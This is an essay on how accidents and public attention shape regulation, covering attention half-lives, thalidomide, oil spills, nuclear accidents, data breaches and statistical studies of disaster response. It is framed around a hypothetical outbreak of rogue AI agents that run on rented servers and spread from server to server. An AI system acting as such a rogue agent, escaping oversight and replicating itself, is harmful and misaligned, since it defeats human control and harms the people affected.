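Attention also fell quickly at first in other studies. In *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020), the use of hurricane hashtags on Twitter had an average half-life of 1.3 days. The storms that drew the most attention, such as Harvey and Sandy, also had a slower second decline with a half-life of a few weeks. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) covers 2,362 people who had died. On average, the burst of mentions that followed a death dropped below the person's lasting level of mentions after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

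*Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) reports that the first phase of interest in aircraft crashes on Wikipedia ended after about 3 to 10 days, and that the speed of this initial decline did not depend on the number of deaths. For high-impact crashes, however, a higher peak went with more attention in the long run.

Public attention may be fading faster than it used to. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, studied the 50 most used hashtags worldwide, drawn from about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, while hashtags' average peak popularity barely changed. The paper also reports similar acceleration in phrases from a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments.

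Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues built a model to explain this, in which topics compete for a fixed amount of attention, much as species compete for food. A new topic grows because people imitate one another. As material about it piles up, people get bored and their attention moves to other topics. When people in the model produced and consumed material faster, each topic rose and fell more steeply but peaked at the same level as before, which matches the data from Twitter.

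These numbers don't measure how long reformers have to act. Hashtags are a poor guide to what a congressional committee is working on, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found negligible acceleration in Wikipedia traffic and scientific citations. Most of the measurements also concern a single event, and a person may stop looking up an air crash after two days but still want safer aircraft. Downs wrote about problems such as poverty, which can hold public interest for years.

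### A worked example

A simple formula shows what this kind of decline would mean for a bill:

A(t) = B + (P − B) × 2^(−t/h)

A(t) is attention t weeks after the peak, P is attention at the peak, B is the level at which it settles and h is the half-life of the part that fades. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose attention to rogue agents stood at 10 before an outbreak, jumped to 100 and later settled at 20. The table gives the result for a half-life of three weeks and, for comparison, 13 weeks.

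| Weeks after the peak | Attention if h = 3 weeks | Attention if h = 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 88 |
| 6 | 40 | 78 |
| 12 | 25 | 62 |
| 26 | 20 | 40 |
| 39 | 20 | 30 |

With the three-week half-life, almost none of the peak in attention remains when a bill comes to a vote after nine months (39 weeks), though the subject still gets twice the attention it had before the outbreak. If an emergency measure passes in six weeks, the subject is still getting twice as much again at that point.

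The half-life affects attention a lot in the first months, but much less by the time of the vote. Even if it were two days, as in some of the online data, attention after nine months would still be 20. For slow legislation the important number is B, so it matters why attention would settle above its old level.

Downs explained that the institutions, programmes and policies people create while interest is high almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up early in the "War on Poverty". By 1972 poverty was no longer a central public issue, but the office still existed and many of its programmes had achieved significant success, though with far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively. He added that a once-prominent problem can recapture public interest from time to time, or become attached to whatever problem dominates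 later.

After an outbreak of rogue agents, a public register of incidents could keep publishing reports once television coverage had ended, giving journalists and legislators something to cite. A hearing held the week of the outbreak, by contrast, would leave only a transcript.

Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs did not make clear whether governments act before or after the public realises the cost. If they act before, an agency with employees and clients already exists when enthusiasm fades, and it will remain unless someone acts to abolish it. If they wait, enthusiasm may fade before any agency is created. This is a reason to set up a modest agency in the first weeks, even if the main law takes a year.

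The formula treats the old level of attention as fixed and ignores later events, and both simplifications matter for AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in AI news coverage. Attention might have doubled over nine months without any outbreak, and an observer could wrongly credit the event with the whole rise. Later events can also revive attention. *Memory Remains* (2016) shows how a new plane crash renews interest in old ones. After a co-pilot crashed a Germanwings airliner in March 2015, people went back to the Wikipedia article about American Airlines Flight 587, which had crashed in New York in 2001, although the two articles weren't linked. A second agent incident could similarly renew interest in the Hugging Face attack and give people who sought reforms after it another chance to make their case.

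### Narrative numbing

If attention is finite, too many competing stories might weaken focusing events. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) makes this argument about the period since COVID-19. Policy entrepreneurs need a story that explains what an event means and how to prevent the next one. The article argues that the mass of information, misinformation and political polarisation that came with the pandemic has made such stories less effective and events less able to attract attention.

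Public interest in hurricanes, measured with Google Trends over a one-year period, was significantly lower both during and after the pandemic than before it. The comparison covered six hurricanes before the pandemic, six during it and six after.

This is weak evidence for so broad a claim. Each period includes only six storms, and storms differ greatly. In *Hurricanes and hashtags*, attention to Hurricane Maria in its slower phase took about twice as long to halve as attention to any other storm, so one or two exceptional hurricanes in the earliest group could account for much of the difference. People may also have started getting storm news from places other than Google. The drop during the pandemic is unsurprising, because another crisis dominated the news. The later drop is more interesting, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that misinformation or polarisation caused it. Search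 figures also don't show whether legislators did less.

The article's claim also fits poorly with Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' findings. In their data, more competition shortened attention but left its peaks just as high, whereas numbing should lower them. Their data end before the pandemic, so both findings could be right for their own periods.

It is still plausible that the public could grow numb to reports of rogue agents, because there have already been false alarms, such as the one over the November 2026 outages. A few more could make people slower to believe a true report. A proper test of numbing would compare storms from before and after the pandemic that did similar damage, and would count hearings and bills as well as searches.

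## Technology accidents that changed the law and accidents that did not

Public interest in an accident usually fades within weeks, yet some accidents lead to laws that take more than a year to pass. Others affect far more people and change very little. Comparing accidents that differ in victims, damage, blame, proposals and novelty is one way to find out which of these features reform doesn't require. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars routinely say regulatory laws follow crises or scandals. Famous cases make this pattern look stronger than it is, because people forget most of the accidents that changed nothing.

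### Thalidomide and a bill about drug prices

Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors in dozens of countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, mainly missing or shortened arms and legs, in about 8,000 to 10,000 babies. Only about 17 were born in the United States. John Swann, historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that in roughly seven of those cases the parents had brought the drug in from abroad. Congress nevertheless passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962, one of the most important drug laws in American history.

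That law began as an attempt to lower prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry. He found, for example, that the manufacturer Upjohn charged 14 cents for a diabetes tablet that cost one cent to produce, because the tablet competed with insulin, which was expensive (Wilkening 2019, *The price of pills*). Then a former company executive remarked that some of the products on sale didn't work, and Kefauver widened his inquiry.

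After 17 months of hearings he introduced a bill, S. 1552, in 1961. Its main provisions would have:

- made companies license a new drug to competitors after three years, for a fixed fee of 8%;
- kept new compounds off the market unless they worked better than older ones;
- let the FDA judge whether drugs worked and whether their advertising was true;
- put a simple generic name on every branded drug.

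The manufacturers called the bill a communist attack on free enterprise. The American Medical Association, which depended heavily on drug advertising in its journal, argued that only practising doctors could tell whether a drug worked. Kefauver refused to drop any provision, the Kennedy administration withdrew its support, and by the spring of 1962 the bill was at risk of failing.

Meanwhile an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had been holding up the American application for thalidomide since 1960 because the evidence of safety was too weak. Doctors in Germany and Australia traced the birth defects to the drug in 1961. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, described her findings to FDA officials and later to Congress. A couple of news reports appeared but drew little response. In July Kefauver's staff leaked the story to the *Washington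 Post*, which put it on the front page. A headline reproduced in *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* calls Kelsey the "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market.

The story spread widely after the leak. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the manufacturer had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and that about 20,000 patients had taken them. President Kennedy warned the public that the drug might still be in their medicine cabinets. He signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October, less than three months after the leak.

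The facts about thalidomide had been available for about eight months before they drew wide attention in the US. It became a focusing event there when Senator Estes Kefauver, whose drug bill had stalled, publicised it. For the US it was mostly a near miss, and the American who became famous for it was Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept the drug off the market.

Britain had far more victims than the United States, several hundred of whom survived, but no bill before Parliament. Officials had only begun a quiet debate about drug safety. The government first responded with an expert committee and a "yellow card" scheme for reporting side effects, as *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* recounts. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968 and it took effect in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. So the number of victims can't explain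 why Congress acted so fast. Kefauver's bill probably explains much of the speed, although the two legislatures work differently and Britain had a strong drug export industry to protect.

The same sequence had occurred in the US before. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a useful antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had tested the mixture for taste and colour but not for safety, which no law required. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* puts the deaths at 105. Bills to strengthen drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938, about eight months after the first deaths, President Roosevelt signed one that required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it.

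### Exxon Valdez and a fourteen-year deadlock

Congress first held hearings on a general oil spill law in 1975. Walter B. Jones, who chaired the House committee responsible for shipping, recalled with some bitterness in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989) that his committee then approved a bill in every Congress and that the full House passed a bill in five of those Congresses. The central idea hardly changed. The oil industry would pay into a fund to compensate people when nobody could identify the spiller or when the damage exceeded the spiller's legal liability.

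The main obstacle was disagreement over whether the federal law should override the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds. Jones wanted a single national system, but the Senate would not accept one that weakened the states' laws. The Reagan administration opposed the whole idea from 1981 until 1984.

Three large oil spills did not break the deadlock. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground near Nantucket and leaked about 8.5 million gallons. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and a Mexican well leaked at least 125 million over nine months from June 1979. The discovery of chemical waste under Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, turned attention from oil to toxic dumps. In 1980 Congress created a fund to clean up dumps, but negotiators dropped the oil spill provisions from the bill. Jones complained that the new fund also took the nickname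 "Superfund" from his.

He introduced his bill again on 16 March 1989. Eight days later the Exxon Valdez struck a reef, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the federal ocean agency. The grounding killed nobody, but it coated birds and sea otters in oil, and NOAA (2015) credits the images with galvanising the country. Blame was also easy to assign, because the ship belonged to one very large company and newspapers soon reported that its captain had been drinking.

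Even then the law took almost 17 months. The House passed its bill in November 1989 by 375 votes to 5, but negotiators from the two chambers got stuck. In June 1990, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* (Crow, 1990) suggested that recent tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to act. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August, after unanimous votes in both chambers. *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (Moorman and Stone) attributes the unanimity to the Exxon Valdez and to three other spills within 24 hours in June 1989. NOAA's timeline lists ten further spills between the Exxon Valdez and the signing, so attention to the first spill did not have to last the full 17 months.

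In *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, Mulkern (2010) reports a more mundane reason for the delay from a lawyer who had worked for the Republicans on Jones's committee. The lawyer said the spill did not happen in an election year, so Congress had more time and took it.

The same article appeared four months after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing far more oil than the Exxon Valdez. The rig's regulator tightened its drilling rules, but Congress never lifted the cap on oil companies' liability, though many Democrats wanted to abolish it. Mulkern's interviewees blamed sharper divisions between the parties and, in one case, a shortage of striking pictures. The effect of the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989 must have owed a lot to the politics of the time, since a worse accident did so little to change the liability law.

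### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after a cooling failure that operators' mistakes made worse. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and an attempted cover-up, had opened in cinemas twelve days earlier, so many Americans had just seen a similar accident on screen.

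Blame for the accident was spread among a faulty valve, badly trained operators, the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. It concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not pursue safety effectively, and proposed restructuring the agency and writing many of the commission's recommendations into law.

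Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept all five and gave the chairman more power. NRC's *Task V.E*, a review of the legislation that the accident might require, records that the 1980 reorganisation plan made the chairman responsible for acting for the commission in emergencies. It also mentions a 1983 amendment that let the agency change a plant's licence before holding a hearing when safety required it. In 1980 Congress tied new operating licences to local emergency plans, but it passed no general reform of nuclear safety.

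Most of the reform took place inside the regulator and the industry. The NRC issued new requirements for operator training, emergency planning and control rooms. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows each company how its performance compares with the others'.

Birkland attributes the modest political results of Three Mile Island to the accident's intangible effects and to an arena that was already highly polarised. By 1979 supporters and opponents of nuclear power had been fighting for years, and each side could fit the accident into what it already believed. Another, less political explanation is that the NRC already had the legal power to order most of the changes it wanted, so reformers had less need of Congress. Counting only statutes therefore understates the accident's effect on policy.

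### The Equifax breach

On 7 September 2017 Equifax, one of the three companies that keep credit records on most American adults, announced that hackers had stolen personal details, including Social Security numbers. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the number of people affected at 145.5 million or more. Equifax had failed to install a fix for a known flaw despite a government warning.

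Blame was therefore about as clear as it gets in a computer break-in. The chief executive left and then appeared at a series of hearings. Proposals were also available, since Congress had discussed a national law on notifying victims of data breaches after earlier incidents. In January 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner introduced a bill to fine credit bureaus $100 for each person whose data they lost, plus $50 for each additional item of data. Without a cap, the basic fine for this breach would have exceeded $14 billion, but the bill limited fines to half of a company's yearly revenue, or three-quarters in cases of extreme negligence.

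None of these bills became law. American Banker's *D.C. was up in arms over Equifax breach* (2018) found only three related measures a year later, all in a law meant mainly to relax bank regulation. The most useful one let people freeze their credit files for free, so that nobody else could borrow in their name. An analyst complained to the magazine that this put the responsibility on consumers. U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, objected that the measure also replaced the states' own freeze laws.

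Several things worked against reformers after the Equifax breach. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and wanted less regulation, and CBS News' *Equifax regulations unlikely under GOP-led Congress* pointed out that none of them had co-sponsored the new bills. Such breaches were also familiar. Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018) observed that about once a year a cybersecurity event is supposed to change everything, such as the hacks of Sony in 2014 and of the government's personnel office in 2015. By the first anniversary, congressional staff who called a leading privacy group were more likely to bring up Cambridge Analytica, a scandal over Facebook data, than Equifax.

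The harm was also hard to see and could not be photographed. Most victims noticed nothing, and a person whose identity was stolen two years later could seldom tell which breach was responsible.

Outside Congress, New York State imposed cybersecurity requirements on credit bureaus. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million in a settlement with two federal agencies and 48 state attorneys general, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. The authorities reached that settlement under existing laws, so the breach led to enforcement but little new law.

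### Aircraft, a pipeline and two reactors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. American regulators let the plane keep flying after the first crash and grounded it days after the second, which fits Kingdon's observation that a single accident can pass for a fluke. Families brought photographs of the dead to Congress. In December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, Congress passed a law tightening aircraft certification as part of a huge spending bill.

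In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. The Transportation Security Administration already had authority over pipelines, and within three weeks it ordered operators to report cyberattacks. In March 2022 Congress passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure generally, but it left the details to a cybersecurity agency, which did not publish its draft rule until April 2024. The Colonial attack still led to much more policy change than the Equifax breach, even though it affected fewer people and did less lasting harm.

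Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents with the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear events. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties within five months. One requires countries to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across borders, and the other covers emergency assistance. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, governments adopted a non-binding action plan.

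### The cases compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements made with knowledge of how the cases ended. The last column stops at adoption, the fourth step on the ladder from attention to enforcement.

| Case | Identifiable victims | Vivid harm | Clear blame | Ready proposals | Novelty | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4: law in about 8 months |
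| Thalidomide in the US, 1962 | Few at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4: law in under 3 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | No | Divided | Partly | Yes | 4: mainly rules from the regulator |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4: two treaties in 5 months |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | No people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4: law in 17 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3 on liability; 4 for drilling rules |
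| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No new treaty |
| Equifax, 2017 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 for the main bills; 4 for minor measures |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 4: law 21 months after the second crash |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 4: order in 3 weeks, law in 10 months |

The Exxon Valdez and Colonial Pipeline cases both led to federal laws without any well-known human victim, so an accident evidently doesn't need identifiable victims to change the law. Clear blame does little to distinguish the accidents that changed the law from those that did not, because Equifax and BP, the company behind the Deepwater Horizon well, were as easy to blame as Exxon.

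Vivid harm is a better predictor of new laws. Every American accident in the table that led to a substantial new law within two years had damage that people could picture, such as a deformed baby, an oiled otter or an empty petrol station. Equifax and Three Mile Island had no such damage, and neither led to such a law. But vivid harm isn't enough, because people watched oil pour from the Deepwater Horizon well on live video for weeks and no substantial new law followed within two years.

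The novelty of an accident has no consistent effect on whether the law changes. Three Mile Island was the first accident of its kind at an American commercial plant and frightened people far out of proportion to the damage, which gave it a high signal value. But the second 737 MAX crash had more effect than the first, and the Exxon Valdez followed two decades of notorious tanker spills. Repetition seems to have helped reformers when a proposal was already moving, but in the case of the Equifax breach it made people resigned.

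The table leaves out politics, which may explain more than any of its columns. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground, President Bush wanted an environmental record to campaign on. When Equifax was breached in 2017, the president and Congress had come to power promising to cut regulation. Under a different Congress, the breach might well have become a standard example of a focusing event that changed the law.

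### What a waiting bill does, and what it costs

The most obvious advantage of a finished bill is that it saves time. Kefauver's staff had more than 10,000 pages of testimony by the time thalidomide became front-page news. Legislators starting from nothing in July 1962 could hardly have passed a drug law by October, and the British took six years to pass theirs.

After years of argument, everyone also knows which clause is the main obstacle. Once an accident has made it embarrassing to block a bill altogether, opponents can concentrate on removing the part they mind most. Kefauver and Jones both got their laws through by losing the provisions they had fought for hardest. Kefauver lost his patent and price provisions. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, a 1962 newspaper report, announced his victory in one headline and the defeat of his plan to lower prices in the next. Jones's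 committee voted 26 to 16 in June 1989 to override state liability laws, but the final act left those laws alone.

A sponsor with a bill waiting also has a reason to look for a suitable event. Without Kefauver's leak, American newspapers might have kept treating thalidomide as a foreign story.

The drawback is that the law may match the existing bill better than it matches the event. The best-known part of the 1962 law requires companies to prove that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. It was unsafe, and the 1938 law already required proof of safety, which is how Kelsey had been able to block it. Other parts of the 1962 law matched the event closely because FDA staff drafted them after the scandal broke, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains. They required informed consent from patients in trials and ended the system under which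 a drug could go on sale automatically if the agency missed its deadline. The mixture confused people at the time, and Time (1962) reported that few doctors or patients could work out what Congress had enacted.

The 1938 law was a similar mixture. FDA's *Part II* recounts that the agency had wanted authority over cosmetics and medical devices for years, and got it after a disaster that didn't involve either.

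The oil spill law reused figures and ideas from earlier bills. Jones admitted in 1989 that his latest bill "looks a lot like the bills of previous years". A 1987 House bill had limited the liability of offshore facilities to $75 million, and the 1990 act used the same figure for damages. According to one of Mulkern's interviewees, Bush had threatened to veto a bill without a cap. Twenty years later, Deepwater Horizon caused damage many times greater than that cap. But the Alaskan spill also improved the bill. It had overwhelmed the state and federal response, so Congress required oil companies to prepare response plans and added the requirement for double hulls, neither of which had been the point of Jones's compensation fund.

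Whether a poor fit is bad depends on the merits of the waiting bill. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and objects to the animal testing it entrenched. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, so routine tests on them would have missed the danger. But the requirement to prove effectiveness made the randomised controlled trial standard in medicine, and some of the drugs that never reached the market presumably didn't work. We can't tell from the drop in approvals alone which effect was larger.

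Some of the law's consequences ran against its sponsor's aims. The new trials were expensive, and *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, those for diseases too rare to repay the cost of development, to the period after 1962. Approval also took longer, and in 1984 Congress compensated companies by extending their patents. Wilkening points out that this was the opposite of what Kefauver had set out to achieve.

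A ready proposal can sit unused for years, as Jones's did, and opponents of regulation can have one ready too. The measure that followed the Equifax breach passed as part of a bank deregulation bill because that bill was advancing through Congress. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is about evaluating advanced AI models, which would do little by itself to find rogue agents already running on rented servers. After an outbreak, its sponsors would have to fit new provisions to an old bill in a hurry, as Kefauver did.

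### When accidents lead to treaties

An accident can also lead governments to make agreements with one another, which is harder because no legislature can outvote a country that refuses. Writers on AI governance have compared nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and recent epidemics to find out when a warning shot produces a treaty. They name five conditions:

- Institutional capacity: an established body can bring governments together and draft an agreement. Chernobyl supports this best. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts, treaty lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member. The UN Environment Programme did similar work on ozone.
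- Attribution: the cause is beyond serious dispute. Fallout over Europe came unmistakably from a Soviet reactor. Governments still argue about whether COVID-19 began in a laboratory, and the quarrel made cooperation harder.
- Cross-border harm: several countries suffer directly. Chernobyl contaminated land as far away as Scandinavia. Three Mile Island did not harm any other country, and no treaty followed it.
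- Political alignment: the governments and industries that matter have reasons to agree. The chemical company DuPont had opposed limits on the gases that destroy ozone, but it came to support them once it had substitutes to sell. After COVID-19, rivalry between the US and China worked against agreement.
- Available solutions: a technical or legal remedy exists already. DuPont's substitutes are one example. The atomic agency had also issued voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance before Chernobyl, and the two treaties built on them.

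The ozone case resembles Kefauver's bill in that most of the work on regulation was done before the focusing event. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

COVID-19 harmed every country and the World Health Organization already existed, but having the right institution was not enough to produce a strong treaty quickly. Member states took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the one they adopted in 2025 has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States.

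An available international atomic agency and a known cause were also not enough to change international law after Fukushima. Most of the damage fell on Japan, and treaties on notification and assistance already existed, so governments had less left to agree on. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on the safety of reactor design, but a conference in 2015 rejected it, with the US and Russia among the opponents, and issued a declaration without legal force.

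These conditions work better as a checklist than as a theory, because the cases are few and well known and the conditions overlap. Political alignment is hard to judge until governments have signed or refused. An outbreak of AI agents would probably cause cross-border harm within hours, because computing power can be rented almost everywhere. Attribution could be much harder than it was for Chernobyl. Swedish technicians detected the fallout two days after the explosion and could soon tell roughly where it had come from, but a copy of a freely available model looks the same no matter who first ran it.

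## Statistical studies of many events

Accidents like thalidomide and the Exxon Valdez are famous partly because major laws followed, so they are a poor guide to how often accidents lead to reform. Statistical studies try to correct for this by counting every event of a certain kind, whether or not reform followed.

### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose a country adopted ten safety reforms in 50 years, each of them soon after an accident. Anyone who studies those ten reforms will find an accident before every one, and may conclude that accidents bring reform. Now suppose the country had 200 comparable accidents in those years. Reform followed ten of the 200, or 5%. It is still true that 100% of the reforms followed an accident, but someone who wants to know what the next accident will do needs the 5%. (All these numbers are invented.)

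Even 5% could overstate the effect of accidents. Two hundred accidents in 50 years is one every three months, so any law would come soon after some accident, even if legislators passed it for unrelated reasons. To measure the effect of accidents, a researcher also needs to know how often reform happens in years or places without them.

Statistics can contain the same mistake. A 2012 study by van Assche found that about 40% of the large jumps in attention on the Belgian government's agenda had to do with focusing events. Because this figure starts from the jumps, it does not show how many similar events the government ignored.

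### Which events reach the agenda

Birkland starts from the events in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He reports that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups often mobilised afterwards, some to widen the debate and others to contain it. The effects differed between the four fields, partly because the fields had different policy communities. Earthquake safety, for instance, is technical and mostly engages engineers and scientists, while hurricanes are easier for the public to follow, so the two can mobilise different groups.

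This evidence concerns whether an issue gets a place on the agenda, the second step on the way from attention to enforcement. It comes from a comparison of only four fields, which differ in many ways besides how well their interest groups are organised, so organisation may not have caused the difference.

Events abroad face more competition for attention. The world has about 16 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or more, and in the 2000s it had over 1,700 terrorist acts a year that killed or injured someone. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, asked which of these crises the European Council took up. The Council is the regular summit of the EU's national leaders, and it met only a few times a year for most of the period she studied, 1975 to 2012.

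Some of its choices look arbitrary. The leaders issued a declaration on the Iranian earthquake of June 1990 but said nothing about the one in Haiti in January 2010, which killed and affected more than five times as many people. Their next meeting after the Haiti earthquake was an informal summit on the Greek debt crisis. They condemned the Moscow theatre siege of 2002 but did not mention the Beslan school siege two years later, although the numbers of dead and injured hostages were similar.

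Over the whole period, crises that people had caused were more likely to reach the agenda than natural disasters. Crises were also more likely to reach it if they killed more people or happened close to the EU, and less likely if they had to compete with other crises. Once a crisis was on the agenda, strategic interests determined how much attention it got, and crises in neighbouring countries and large trading partners got more.

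Alexandrova could use a simple design to link attention to an event, because a declaration about an earthquake mentions the earthquake. Her explanations of why some events drew attention are less certain because they rest on correlations. If they also hold for technology, a rogue agent outbreak would be more likely to draw attention because it is man-made, but less likely if it killed nobody and had no clear location.

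### How other news affects the response

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine killings, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

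Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this happens regularly. They used data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, of which 19% received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would not have shown whether coverage itself affected relief.

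The study used two instrumental variables, factors that affected how much news coverage a disaster received but had nothing to do with the victims' needs. One was the Olympic Games, which take up a lot of airtime. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. When a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson in October 1995, the top three items took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

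An additional 2.4 minutes of news pressure reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. If lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief, dividing the second figure by the first implies that a news story raises the chance of relief by roughly 75 points. The same calculation for the Olympics gives more than 100 points, which is impossible and shows how imprecise these estimates are. Using both news pressure and the Olympics, with more controls, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated the effect at 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

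That figure applies only to borderline disasters, those that make the news on a slow day but not on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to receive relief whatever else was on television, while many small floods had no chance of it. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by 16 percentage points at most. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one at an ordinary time to have the same chance of relief, and one in the busiest news period in the data needed about six times as many as one in the quietest.

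Big news might also distract officials, in which case the study would overstate the effect of television coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by leaving out the four most political Summer Olympics, and separately by leaving out the busiest third of each year's news. The estimates changed little, though they were less precise in the second check.

Coverage also depended heavily on the type of disaster. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but fewer than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. For every person killed by a volcano, almost 39,000 people would have to die in a food shortage to get the same expected coverage. An outbreak of agents that spread slowly from server to server would be at the same disadvantage as a drought, because it would have no single dramatic day to report.

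A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. This result is more encouraging for reformers who worry that repeated incidents will numb the public, but three days is a short time, and the public may still tire of a problem over several years.

None of this relief required a new law. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 at first under an existing programme. The study is therefore most informative about how officials use powers they already hold, such as those the Transportation Security Administration used after the Colonial Pipeline attack. An AI regulator with emergency powers might be similarly sensitive to the day's news. One busy news week probably matters less to legislation, because Congress takes so long over a bill.

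### More bills, but not reliably more laws

Researchers can use US states to study both proposals and laws, because each state writes its own gun laws and a mass shooting directly affects only one or two states at a time. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) compared 169 mass shootings since 1989 with the 20,409 gun bills introduced and 3,199 gun laws enacted in the states between 1990 and 2014. They counted a shooting if it killed at least four people, had no connection with gangs or drugs, and was not mainly a family killing.

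Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that had a shooting with the change in other states. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that legislators in one state introduce 20 gun bills in the year before a shooting and 25 in the year after, while legislators in other states go from 20 to 22. Something national probably explains two of the five additional bills, and the method attributes the other three to the shooting. This works only if shootings don't tend to occur in states that were about to legislate anyway. Luca and colleagues tested 32 economic, social and political measures as predictors of where shootings occur, and only unemployment predicted them. They also assigned fake shootings at random 1,000 times to check that the method did not regularly find effects where there were none.

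A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the following year, or 2.4 more in an average state, even though mass shootings accounted for only about 0.13% of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting led to as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. Each additional hour of evening news about guns was also associated with about 13% more bills, but deadlier shootings get more coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the deaths.

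The number of gun laws that states enacted rose by only about 9%, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, partly because laws are rarer than bills. An average state enacted between two and three gun laws a year, so a 9% rise would mean about one additional law for every four shootings, which a study of this size could easily miss.

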